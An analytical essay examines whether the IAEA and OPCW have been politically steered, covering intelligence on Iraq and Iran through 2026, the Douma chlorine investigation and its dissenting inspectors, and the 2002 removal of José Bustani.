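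Their other work suggests that governments choose deliberately whether to disclose violations. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson model an enforcer, such as the United States, that discovers a violation by state A that state B doesn't know about. If the enforcer can punish A hard enough to make it stop, it does best to publicize the violation. If it can't, it keeps quiet, because publicity would leave A's program in place and give B a reason to start its own. B may feel threatened or conclude that the rules no longer mean much. Declassified American records fit this pattern, showing that officials hid other countries' nuclear progress when they thought it was irreversible and likely to spread.

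Secrecy thus brings the IAEA more evidence, but it also gives the suppliers of that evidence influence over whom the agency investigates. Suppose a government knows of five hidden sites in a rival country and five in an allied one. It tells the IAEA only about the rival's five, and inspectors confirm four with their own samples. Every finding is accurate, yet the public record shows four violations by the rival and none by the ally. Checking the documents for forgery would not reveal this bias, because they are all genuine.

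### The forged papers on Niger

In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The IAEA asked for the evidence, and in February the United States gave it copies of letters that appeared to record a sale of uranium by Niger to Iraq.

IAEA staff compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed. He also reported that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program in Iraq.

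This is good evidence that the United States had not captured the agency. ElBaradei contradicted the agency's most powerful member on a question of war, when that member most wanted a different answer. But the finding had little effect on the decision to invade. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that he thought ElBaradei was wrong about Iraq's nuclear program, and the invasion began that same week.

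The staff were also unusually well placed to test the letters. The letters contained names and dates that anyone could look up. Niger, a third country, could supply genuine letters for comparison, and inspectors were working inside Iraq at the time. The staff had fewer of these advantages with the documents on Iran.

### The documents on Iran

From 2005 onward, the United States and other governments gave the IAEA material that the agency called the "alleged studies". The material described Iranian work on converting uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning the front section of a missile to carry a nuclear warhead. Iran said the documents were forged.

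The origin of the documents remains disputed. Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA until 2006, cites the journalist Gareth Porter, whose source was a former German official. The official said German intelligence got the documents in 2004 from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exiled opposition group that wants to overthrow Iran's government. Jenkins says the agency never showed Iran the full collection and that nobody has satisfactorily explained some errors in it. ElBaradei and some of his advisers at first doubted that the documents were authentic.

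Jenkins also suggests why someone might have forged supporting evidence. In autumn 2007 ElBaradei was close to settling the agency's remaining questions about Iran, which would have deprived Western governments of a means of pressure. New information that seemed to support the studies then arrived, and by early 2008 the agency was writing of a "possible military dimension". Jenkins concedes there is no proof of forgery. A motive to forge is weak evidence of forgery, particularly when the same governments would also have had a motive to pass on genuine documents. But the secrecy made it much harder for Iran to prove any forgery.

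Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei in 2009, set out the agency's findings on Iran in an annex to his November 2011 report. The agency's staff drew on information from more than ten member states, their own inquiries and some information from Iran itself, and judged it credible overall. They concluded that Iran had run a structured program of work relevant to a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003, and that some activities might have continued afterward.

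Agreement among ten governments is weaker evidence than it seems if they have been exchanging intelligence, because several may be passing on information from the same source. The agency's own inquiries therefore carry more weight. Hibbs considers the annex's publication a calculated risk, and he thinks the agency's credibility in such cases ultimately depends on the Director General's judgment. Russia complained that the agency was becoming "intelligence-driven". By Jenkins's account, the annex persuaded European governments to adopt harsh economic sanctions.

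A year later somebody leaked another document, a graph of nuclear weapon yields, to the Associated Press. The AP said its sources were officials of a country critical of Iran's program who wanted to strengthen the case for stopping it. Amano would neither confirm nor deny that the IAEA had seen the graph. Hibbs thinks it probably had, and that its staff had argued over whether the graph was genuine. A government that gives material to the IAEA can also give it to the press, and the IAEA then can't explain its doubts without revealing what it holds.

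The agency's final assessment, issued in December 2015, largely upheld the claim of a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, but concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. The Board closed the matter that month as part of implementing the nuclear deal that Iran had reached with six powers in July. Governments that wanted the deal to survive had an interest in closing the file, while others had had an interest in keeping it open.

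In 2018, Israel's foreign intelligence service seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. That September, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. IAEA inspectors took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. Although the tip came from a hostile government, the finding was based on the agency's own sampling, so unlike the earlier evidence, it did not depend on whether somebody had forged a document. Iran could still dispute how the particles got there.

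On May 31, 2025, Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, sent the Board a comprehensive report on the undeclared sites. The agency concluded that three of them had belonged to an undeclared structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It had no credible indications that such a program was continuing.

Iran argues that the Board settled these matters in 2015. Grossi replied in a letter of October 13, 2026, that the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 concern undeclared material that the agency has identified since 2020 and that Iran has not explained. He summarized the letter a month later in his report to the Board, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). Grossi's distinction is reasonable for the uranium particles but less clear-cut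 for the history, because the May 2025 report described work from the same period that the 2015 assessment had covered.

### From the resolution of June 2025 to November 2026

On June 12, 2025, the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Israel began bombing Iran the next day and continued until June 24. The United States struck the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all inspectors at the end of the month for their safety.

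On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. In September he and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. But on November 20 the Board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran declared the same day that the Cairo agreement was no longer in force.

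Grossi told Reuters in January 2026 that his inspectors had visited all 13 declared facilities that were not bombed, but none of the three bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran* (2026). Inspectors had last seen Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on June 10, 2025, as Citizen Digital's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* (2026) reports. The missing material was at or near the bombed sites. In February 2026 the agency noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the uranium. Iran refused a request to look inside.

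The United States and Israel again attacked Iran, including its nuclear sites, on February 28, 2026, while Washington and Tehran were negotiating. On June 10 the Board found Iran non-compliant for a second time. A week later the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Grossi took this to mean that inspections would begin soon. An Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, insisted that they would begin only after a final agreement and an end to sanctions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*. President Trump declared the memorandum over on July 8.

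On September 9, 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China, which voted against, can veto any action there. They and Iran said the decision risked "politicizing what should fundamentally remain a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi told the Council on October 27 that reviving parts of the Cairo agreement could help. On November 13 he reported that inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power reactor and that he could not confirm that Iran's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

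Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said on November 29 that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites until it condemned the attacks on them, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

### Did the agency slant its wording?

In June 2025, after the bombing had begun, Grossi said his agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a nuclear weapon. Esmaeil Baqaei, a spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry, told him this came too late. According to TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief* (2025), Baqaei said Grossi had obscured this truth in an "absolutely biased report". Baqaei also said that European governments and the United States then used the report to obtain the non-compliance resolution, and that Israel used it as a pretext for war.

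The May 2025 report stated that the agency had no credible indications of an ongoing structured program, so it does not support the charge that Grossi hid this. The non-compliance resolution concerned Iran's failure to explain old material and did not find that Iran was about to build a bomb. Anyone who cited the resolution as proof of an imminent bomb overstated it, which is politicization in how a finding is used.

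The one-day gap between the vote and the first strikes is weak evidence of coordination. The Board meets every June, so anyone planning an attack could have timed it to follow the meeting.

Gharibabadi made a more specific complaint in June 2026, reported in Politis' *Iran Accuses IAEA of Politicising Oversight of Nuclear Programme*. He objected that the agency kept mentioning Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent, although the nonproliferation treaty sets no upper limit. He is right about the treaty, but the Board had asked Grossi to report enrichment levels, and a report on a uranium stockpile would be of little use without them.

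His best argument was that nobody may bomb the inspected sites and then hold the resulting lack of access against Iran. In its report that month, the agency acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation but insisted that inspections could not wait. The agency was right that it could not verify the material, whoever caused the problem. The Board decided the separate question of whether Iran deserved a finding of non-compliance for it. Iran had also begun to restrict inspectors in 2021, as The Jerusalem Post (2026) points out, so the attacks do not explain the whole loss of access.

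### Did the agency pass information to the attackers?

Iran has accused Grossi of giving sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*. Iran has also called the demand for wartime inspections an attempt to gather intelligence for further attacks. UNSCOM's history makes such a charge easier to believe, but it isn't evidence about the IAEA in 2025. The choice of targets doesn't show a leak either, because the locations of Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been public for years, and American intelligence had exposed Fordow in 2009.

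Iran has better grounds to worry about future inspections, which could help an attacker even if nobody leaks. In November 2025 the Board, which includes the United States, passed a resolution asking Grossi to report where Iran keeps its enriched uranium, how much there is and in what chemical form. If inspectors entered the Isfahan tunnels and reported that the uranium was still there, they would be doing what the safeguards agreement requires, but a government planning another strike would learn where to aim. The agency could perhaps report less detail about locations, but the members who most want that detail are the ones Iran fears.

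Grossi dismissed the argument that war makes inspections too dangerous by pointing out that his inspectors have worked throughout the war in Ukraine. That example addresses the concern about inspectors' safety but not the concern that they could help an enemy choose targets, because Ukraine wanted the inspectors there and has not accused them of helping Russia in this way.

### Did the agency fail to condemn the strikes?

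Grossi has not explicitly condemned the attacks. He told the Board in June 2025 that any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA Statute, but he avoided naming the states that had broken this rule. He has also avoided saying which side attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine. This consistency counts against the idea that he was protecting the United States and Israel in particular.

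The Board's record is less consistent. In 1981 it strongly condemned Israel for bombing an Iraqi reactor, but it has adopted no such resolution about the attacks on Iran. Iran's mission in Vienna cites declassified documents to argue that even in 1981 Washington threatened the agency's budget to prevent Israel's full suspension. Different governments hold the seats now, and the United States took part in the later attacks. The contrast suggests that the Board's willingness to condemn depends on who did the bombing and who has the votes. It provides little evidence about whether the agency's technical staff are honest.

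A condemnation might not restore access, because Iran's conditions have shifted. In January 2026 Eslami wanted the agency to clarify its position on the strikes and to write a protocol for inspecting damaged sites. In June Gharibabadi wanted sanctions lifted first. In November Iran, Russia and China asked for credible assurances against new attacks and an end to all threats, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. Access is one of the few things Iran still has to bargain with, so Iran would probably keep withholding it whatever Grossi said.

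### Israel's opposite charge

In 2023, Israeli officials accused the agency of capitulating to Iranian pressure after it closed two of its disputes with Iran. Grossi answered that "we never ever water down our standards" and called the agency neutral, impartial and technical, Al-Monitor reported.

Complaints from both sides are poor evidence that a body is fair, although people often treat them as proof. Both sides would probably complain whether or not the body was captured. As an invented example, suppose a body has a 20 percent chance of being captured, and both sides would complain about a captured body 90 percent of the time and an honest one 95 percent of the time. Complaints from both sides should then lower the estimated chance of capture from 20 percent to about 19 percent.

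Complaints from both sides rule out the possibility that the agency always gives one side everything it wants. It could still have favored Iran in 2023 and the West in 2025, or favored one side only on some questions. Statements that governments make against their own interests would be better evidence, but they are rare. When Iran, Russia and China relied on Grossi's report in their November statement, it was where the report helped them show that Iran had cooperated at Bushehr.

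### The claim about the agency's analysis software

After the strikes of June 2025, some commentators claimed that software from Palantir, an American company whose customers include intelligence agencies, had generated or slanted the IAEA's suspicions about Iran. The IAEA had rebuilt its safeguards computer systems between 2015 and 2018 in a project called MOSAIC, and Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the agency's analysis relied on Palantir software.

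The company's customers give people a reason to ask whether its software altered any finding, but they don't show that it did. The agency's main conclusions about Iran also have simpler explanations. Inspectors found uranium particles at undeclared sites through sampling and laboratory analysis, and after the strikes they could not verify the stockpile because Iran kept them out.

Software could still introduce bias at an earlier stage. If it helps analysts decide which people, purchases and buildings deserve attention, a forged document in the database could make innocent connections look important, and selective tips could make one country look more active than another. This could happen with software from any supplier. To test whether the software slanted the agency's work on Iran, someone would need to see what it received and which leads it ranked highly, for Iran and for a comparable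 country. Those records would contain the same member-state intelligence that the agency doesn't show to the accused, and without them the claim remains speculation.

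## How the OPCW's findings on Syria were contested

The OPCW's worst dispute began among its own inspectors, whereas the arguments over the IAEA and Iran are mostly about evidence from outside the agency and what governments did with its reports. On April 7, 2018, more than 40 people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that the Syrian army was retaking. The OPCW concluded in 2019 that someone had probably used chlorine there as a weapon, and in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped it. Two former inspectors challenged the first conclusion, and leaked papers showed that the investigators had argued over its wording. The evidence for a chlorine attack from the air is much stronger than the evidence that rebels staged one, but the way the OPCW treated the dissenters made its finding harder to trust.

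### The fight over naming a culprit

The OPCW created its Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but not who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's vote, gave the job of identifying those responsible to a Joint Investigative Mechanism run by the UN and the OPCW. Over the next two years, the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard gas. On October 26, 2017, it also blamed Syria for the sarin that had killed scores of people in Khan Shaykhun that April.

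Two days before that report came out, Russia vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, arguing that the Council should read the report first. It vetoed two more attempts in November, after the report's release, and the mechanism ceased to exist. When people died in Douma five months later, the UN Human Rights Council's general inquiry into the war could still name those responsible, but no specialist chemical weapons body could. On April 10, 2018, Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on identifying those responsible (Masterson, 2020, *Russia Disputes OPCW Findings*).

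Western governments then took the question to the conference of all OPCW members, where no state has a veto. On June 27, 2018, the conference voted 82 to 24 to let the Technical Secretariat identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work a year later. The team could investigate any case where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons were used or likely used, and the old mechanism had not issued a report.

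Russia maintains that the Conference of the States Parties exceeded its powers when it authorised the OPCW to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The conference had cited its duty under the Chemical Weapons Convention to review compliance. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team says it only establishes facts and leaves any verdict of non-compliance to member states, but a government it names can still face consequences. In 2020 the team blamed Syria's air force for attacks on the town of Ltamenah, and the following year OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights.

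A finding that names nobody leaves every government free to blame someone else. Syria had asked the OPCW to come to Douma, and it accused the rebels of faking the attack. Once investigators name an air force, the accused government may face sanctions and its officers may face trial, so it has far more to gain from discrediting the investigators. Attacking their honesty is also more useful than rebutting one laboratory result, because it casts doubt on all their later reports. The power to name culprits also makes a monitoring body more worth capturing, since a false verdict would help the accuser more than a vague one. By November 2019 Russia and its allies were threatening to block the OPCW's budget if it paid for the new team, and China's ambassador warned that the team could turn the organization into a "political tool", according to Dawn's *Chemical warfare watchdog hits back at Syria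 report doubters* (2019).

### From the allegation to the laboratory

The OPCW starts an investigation by checking whether the allegation is worth pursuing. In the Douma case, staff in The Hague searched news reports, blogs and the websites of private organizations, and rated the allegation's credibility as high. The Director-General then ordered an investigation on the ground. According to the interim report (OPCW, 2018), nine inspectors and two interpreters got ready on April 9, and the team entered Syria on April 14. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites that same day, committing themselves to an answer before anyone had taken a sample.

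The inspectors did not reach Douma for another week. Syria said it could guarantee their safety only with the help of Russia's military police, and on April 18 gunmen attacked a UN security party that had gone ahead to assess the first two sites. From April 21 the inspectors visited the most important sites. Most of the dead had been in an apartment block the OPCW calls Location 2, where a yellow gas cylinder lay on a roof terrace with its nozzle over a hole in the concrete. At Location 4 a similar cylinder lay on a bed below another hole. Syrian officials accompanied the inspectors and would not open some locked apartments at Location 2, saying they had no authority to force the doors.

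The team took its own samples and kept a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who had held each one. Inspectors filmed themselves sealing the samples in front of Syrian officials. At the OPCW's laboratory, staff opened the containers with a Syrian representative present, split the samples and sent portions to designated laboratories, national laboratories that have passed the OPCW's competence tests. Syria also received portions, which it could have tested. Splitting the samples makes it hard for one laboratory to fake or botch a result without another noticing.

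Splitting samples does not protect against bad choices about where to swab, which samples to test or how to describe the results. The team collected 129 samples and had 44 analyzed. Some others came from witnesses in a neighboring country, and the chain of custody for those began only when an inspector received them.

Inspectors also interviewed 39 people, 13 of them in Damascus. They let each witness recall events freely before asking questions, and recorded the interviews if the witness agreed. The mission consulted toxicologists and three outside experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy. It judged what it found by the standard of "reasonable grounds", which requires a reliable body of evidence that fits with other information and tends to show that something happened. International inquiries usually use this standard. It is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction and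 doesn't require investigators to exclude every other explanation.

### What the Fact-Finding Mission concluded

The team reached no verdict in its interim report of July 6, 2018. The laboratories had found various chlorinated organic chemicals at both locations, but no trace of a nerve agent such as sarin, which some early accounts had mentioned. The team was still working out what the chemicals indicated and how the cylinders had got there.

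The OPCW's final report, *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2019), came out on March 1 and found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon. The chemical contained reactive chlorine and was "likely" chlorine gas, and it was "possible" that the cylinders were the source. The report named no culprit because the mission's mandate did not include assigning blame, according to DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019).

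Chlorine gas soon disappears, so the laboratories looked for what it leaves behind. In two wood samples they found bornyl chloride, which forms when hydrogen chloride, a breakdown product of chlorine, reacts with a compound in conifer wood. Phosgene, another poison gas, could also have produced bornyl chloride, but it should not produce the trichlorophenol found in all the wood samples. Household bleach can produce trichlorophenol, so someone could in principle have used bleach to fake an attack. The inspectors saw no bleach marks or discoloration at either location, and at Location 4 the metal fittings had corroded. The conclusion that the reactive chlorine was chlorine gas therefore relied partly on what inspectors could see two weeks after the event.

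The medical evidence was weaker. The dead had been buried before the team arrived, and the team examined no bodies. The Secretariat considered exhuming them, and Syria set conditions for this. The Secretariat then dropped the idea because so much time had passed. The mission said that without samples from the bodies, it could not link the victims' symptoms to a particular chemical.

The witnesses gave two conflicting accounts. Some hospital staff said that the patients were suffering from dust and smoke after heavy shelling and that panic began when a stranger ran in shouting "Chemical!" Others described a smell like chlorine but much harsher, a yellow-green cloud, and 43 dead, some with foam at the mouth. The *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objects that the mission merged the testimony into a single account and did not analyze the contradictions. The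 complaint is fair, because although the summary includes both accounts, it does not say which witnesses spoke in Damascus, where the government had an obvious interest in what they said.

### The leaked drafts and emails

In October 2019 an investigator using the name Alex took his complaints to a panel convened by the Courage Foundation, a group that supports whistleblowers. One panelist was José Bustani, whom OPCW members had removed as Director-General in 2002. WikiLeaks then published drafts of the interim report and some of the team's emails. Alex was quoted as saying that managers had doctored the first draft to hide the doubts it recorded.

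al-bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* compares the drafts with the published texts. The author, the British journalist Brian Whitaker, has long argued that Russia and Syria spread disinformation about these attacks, but readers can check his comparison against the documents. The first draft ran to 116 pages and the published interim report to 26. Without the annexes, the difference was 30 pages to 11. Much of the missing material reappeared in the final report. Some of the cuts hurt the case for an attack, such as a passage on how gas from the roof could have spread down the stairwell. Alex had reportedly said that the draft described a "non chemical-related event". In fact the draft listed this as one possibility and said there was too little evidence to decide.

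The managers also changed what kind of document it was. One leaked version, the OPCW's *Report on the Progress of the Fact-Finding Mission* (2018), presented the mission's "findings and conclusions", but the published version was only "an update".

On June 22, 2018, one of the investigators emailed the Director-General's chief of cabinet to complain that the managers' draft had introduced "an unintended bias". Three of the email's objections were about wording. The draft said chlorine had "likely" come from the cylinders, called the levels of chlorinated chemicals "high" when some were only one or two parts per billion, and used an inaccurate chemical term. The OPCW had corrected all three by the final report, which makes a systematic effort to suppress the team's doubts seem unlikely.

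An exchange on July 5 looks worse for the managers. The investigators had wanted the interim report to say that the chlorinated chemicals were present only in trace amounts. The day before publication, Sami Barrek, the team leader, deleted the sentence that said so. When a colleague asked whether he was acting "unilaterally", he replied that most of the team supported him. Another colleague warned that readers on either side could misuse the results, and called it "a political wordsmithing situation, not purely technical".

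The final report based its conclusion on the "levels" of these chemicals without discussing what the levels were. The Courage Foundation's panel pointed out in its *Analytical Points* (2019) that the team had gathered control samples to measure the normal background but had reported no results for them. A chemist therefore could not use the report to check whether the levels in the two buildings were unusual. Whitaker cites an article by the investigative website Bellingcat, which argues that trace levels are to be expected after such an attack. That may well be right, but the OPCW could have settled the question by publishing the numbers.

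Alex also alleged outside pressure. He told the journalist Jonathan Steele that on July 4, 2018, the chief of cabinet had brought in three American officials, who told members of the drafting team that Syria had carried out a gas attack. If this happened, it was a serious lapse, regardless of what the officials said. But the meeting seems to have had little effect, since the report published two days later did not conclude that anyone had used chlorine.

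### Were the cylinders dropped or placed?

The rebels had no aircraft, so if the cylinders fell from the air, the government dropped them. If someone carried them into the buildings, the attack may have been staged. Ian Henderson, a South African engineer who had been one of the OPCW's first inspection team leaders, wrote in an assessment dated February 27, 2019, two days before the final report, that there was a "higher probability that both cylinders were manually placed". He thought the appearance of the cylinders and their surroundings did not fit a fall from an aircraft. The assessment appeared online in May.

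The mission's three outside experts had reached a different conclusion. They used computer models to simulate a steel cylinder hitting reinforced concrete and found that the damage at both locations was consistent with such an impact. According to al-bab's *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* (2019), Fernando Arias, Director-General since July 2018, told member states that the three had worked independently, used different methods and come to the same conclusions.

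Agreement among three experts should count for more than one engineer's dissent, but the experts and the engineer, Henderson, answered slightly different questions. The final report says that a falling cylinder could have made the holes. Henderson asked whether that was the more likely explanation. Something else, such as a shell, might have made a similar hole, and someone could have placed a cylinder beside it later. Engineers would need the experts' full reports to compare the two analyses, but the OPCW published only summaries.

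Arias also said that Henderson's view was left out of the report because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's mandate, and that he had therefore arranged for Henderson to submit it to the new identification team. This reply is weak because, if the mission was allowed to report that the damage fitted a falling cylinder, it was also allowed to report an argument that it did not. Both describe damage to concrete, and both point toward a culprit.

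Russia used Henderson's work, apparently before it was public. On April 26, 2019, it sent the OPCW a critique of the final report with several phrases that closely match his. Arias said that in March he had received the first sign of a possible leak. Russia may have obtained the paper early, or the two texts may share a source. This is good evidence that a government used the dissent for political ends, but it has no bearing on whether Henderson's calculations were correct.

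### How the OPCW treated the dissenters

Two weeks after the final report, Henderson wrote to Arias that about 20 inspectors were concerned. He said that only one of the people who wrote the report had worked on the ground in Douma. He also said that the team in Douma had agreed, when it left Syria, that there were serious inconsistencies, but that the conclusion had then "turned completely in the opposite direction". Nobody has published the names of the 20 inspectors. In May 2019 the OPCW suspended Henderson and had him escorted from the building.

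Arias ordered an inquiry into breaches of confidentiality, and outside investigators working under the Deputy Director-General interviewed 29 people. The OPCW published the results as the *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which refers to the two dissenters as Inspectors A and B. Inspector A is clearly Henderson. The investigators found that he had disobeyed his team leader's orders by engaging university professors to help with his study, had misled the professors into thinking the OPCW was officially engaging them, and had given them highly protected files. Henderson says a senior official approved the work. The investigators say he got that approval by misleading the official, so both accounts may be literally true.

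Inspector B had helped to draft the interim report and confirmed in writing that he agreed with the published version. He left in August 2018, when his contract expired, but kept approaching staff about the case. Both men refused to cooperate with the inquiry, which called their breaches serious but did not find enough evidence that either had given the assessment to the website.

On substance, the OPCW replied that Henderson and Inspector B had played a limited part and had not seen all the evidence, and that their views had been considered. The first claim is mostly right. Inspector B never left the command post in Damascus because he lacked the required training. Henderson was not formally a member of the mission, although he took measurements at one location and helped to process the cylinders. A colleague complained that the OPCW's press office had misled the public by denying that Henderson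 belonged to the team.

The dissenters hadn't seen much of the evidence, which is a good reason to discount their conclusions. Most of the analysis took place in the seven months after Inspector B left, and Henderson had not seen the witness interviews, the laboratory results or the outside experts' assessments. But Henderson complained that his managers had shut him out after assigning him to analyze the cylinders. If that is true, the OPCW can't answer his complaint by pointing out that he hadn't seen the evidence.

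Despite the claim that the mission considered Henderson's views, neither Arias's statement nor the inquiry explains where his calculations went wrong. In May 2019 the OPCW (2019) answered Syria's and Russia's objections in writing, and some of those answers probably apply to Henderson too, because Russia's objections were so close to his. A short annex to the final report, with his argument and the experts' reply, would have been more convincing than these responses and made the leak much less newsworthy. The remedies listed at the end of the inquiry are confidentiality training, yearly attestations by staff and a review of the rules, none of which gives an inspector a recognized way to record a disagreement.

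Russia took the case to New York in January 2020. At an informal meeting of Security Council members there, Henderson suggested that there may have been no chemical attack. Jean Pascal Zanders, a chemical weapons researcher quoted by Masterson, thinks Russia chose New York because diplomats there knew less about the subject than those in The Hague. Arias called the dissenters' conclusions "erroneous, uninformed, and wrong".

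### The report that named the Syrian air force

After investigating Douma for two years, the Investigation and Identification Team reported on January 27, 2023, that it had reasonable grounds to believe at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped both cylinders between 7:10 and 7:40 in the evening (OPCW, 2023). The helicopter had taken off from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit. The cylinder at Location 2 burst and rapidly released chlorine, killing 43 people, whom the team identified by name. The cylinder at Location 4 leaked slowly and mildly affected the first people to arrive.

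The team did much of what critics had asked for. It sent material to a third designated laboratory, consulted a toxicologist who had not worked on the case before, and hired new experts on how objects fall. These experts simulated almost 80,000 trajectories, and two outside institutions carried out test drops of cylinders. The team also reviewed the earlier experts' work and examined in detail the theory that the attack was staged, including whether someone could have brought in bodies from elsewhere, placed cylinders beside existing holes, or spread bleach or pesticide. It found no concrete information to support any of these scenarios.

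The investigation also had limitations. Syria refused to let the team visit the sites. In July 2021 it notified the OPCW that the two cylinders no longer existed, so nobody can measure them again. The team relied on 66 witness statements and on information from member states, some of which readers can't see. The team also belonged to the organization whose earlier work was in dispute, and worked under the same Director-General.

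Even so, the case for an air attack now rests on several kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake together. Anyone who staged it would have had to collect dozens of bodies with no visible wounds, arrange them over several floors during heavy shelling, leave the right chemicals in the woodwork and match two cylinders to two holes. The dissenters' doubts about symptoms and trace levels were good reasons for caution in 2018, but they were not evidence of staging. Syria and Russia had the opportunity to supply such evidence, but when the team asked Russia for concrete information in early 2022, Russia replied that the team had no legal basis and sent no evidence.

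Arias then overstated the earlier work in his statement accompanying the new report (OPCW, 2023). He said the Fact-Finding Mission had "determined" in 2019 that someone had used highly concentrated chlorine gas. The mission had said the chemical was "likely" chlorine, and its summary did not mention the concentration of any gas. The new report supported the stronger claim, so he did not need to attribute it to the old one.

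The Security Council's discussion of the report on February 7, 2023, was not very productive. According to the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2023), France wanted the Council to hear a detailed technical briefing from Mr. Oñate-Laborde, who had helped write the report, but another delegation had already called on members not to ask him questions.

### What has emerged since Assad's fall

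Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Within weeks, two doctors and a nurse who had treated the wounded in Douma said his government had coerced them into giving false testimony to international investigators, as The New Arab's *Syrian medics say were coerced into false chemical attack testimony* (2024) reports. Tawfik Diab, a survivor whose son died in the attack, said in The World's *Survivors of Assad regime’s chemical attacks are demanding justice — and support* (2025) that security forces took him away ten days after the attack and made him deny it in a mock television interview while Russian soldiers watched.

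These accounts undermine the testimony that there was only smoke and dust in Douma. Local activists were already saying in April 2018 that officials had taken medical workers to Damascus to make forced statements (Snopes, 2018), and the identification team had received what it considered reliable reports of threats against medical staff. The claims of coercion therefore predate the new government, though Syrians may now have as much reason to please it as they once had to please the old one. The retractions remove much of the apparent conflict among witnesses that had troubled the first investigators, but they do not show what fell on the roof.

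The weapons that inspectors have found since then provide less evidence about Douma. In May 2026 the OPCW and the Syrian authorities found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions. Bluewin's *Numerous chemical weapons stockpiles discovered in Syria* reports that some resembled those used in the attacks on Ghouta in 2013 and on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Assad's government had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more, according to JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September.

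The discoveries prove that Assad's government deceived the OPCW about its arsenal, so its denials about Douma deserve less weight. They also vindicate the inspectors who had refused since 2014 to certify Syria's declaration as complete. But published accounts of the discoveries do not mention Douma, and an attack with ordinary industrial chlorine cylinders would not have required a secret stockpile. Russia has not changed its position, and its delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to UN News' *Syria*.

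Syria's new government has also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. If these include flight records from Dumayr airbase for April 7, 2018, investigators could test the 2023 report more directly than anyone has so far. They would have to authenticate the records carefully, because Syria's new leaders fought Assad and have an interest in proving his guilt.

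## Control through appointments, staff, money and mandates

The arguments over Douma concerned the wording of particular reports, but governments can also steer a monitoring body by choosing who runs it and who works there, controlling its money, or ending its mandate. In April 2002 the United States organized the dismissal of José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, after hinting that it might stop paying its dues if he stayed. Bustani later sat on the Courage Foundation's panel on Douma.

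### The removal of José Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, took office in May 1997. Three years later, well before his first term ended, OPCW members renewed his appointment by acclamation until May 2005. The American campaign against him became visible on February 28, 2002, when Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to ask for "a change in management style". Disarmament Diplomacy reports that the State Department circulated a list of 30 complaints a week later.

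American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging money and staff, and of seeking a role for the OPCW outside its mandate. In a statement published by the OPCW (2002), the American delegation called his conduct an "abdication of transparency, of responsibility, and of judgement". Some of this may have been true, but the United States did little to prove it. The Irish Times' *US succeeds in ousting head of chemical weapons body* reports that the delegation promised a document explaining its allegations but did not deliver it, and that several other delegations booed. An American official conceded that Bustani's lapses "are not legal crimes".

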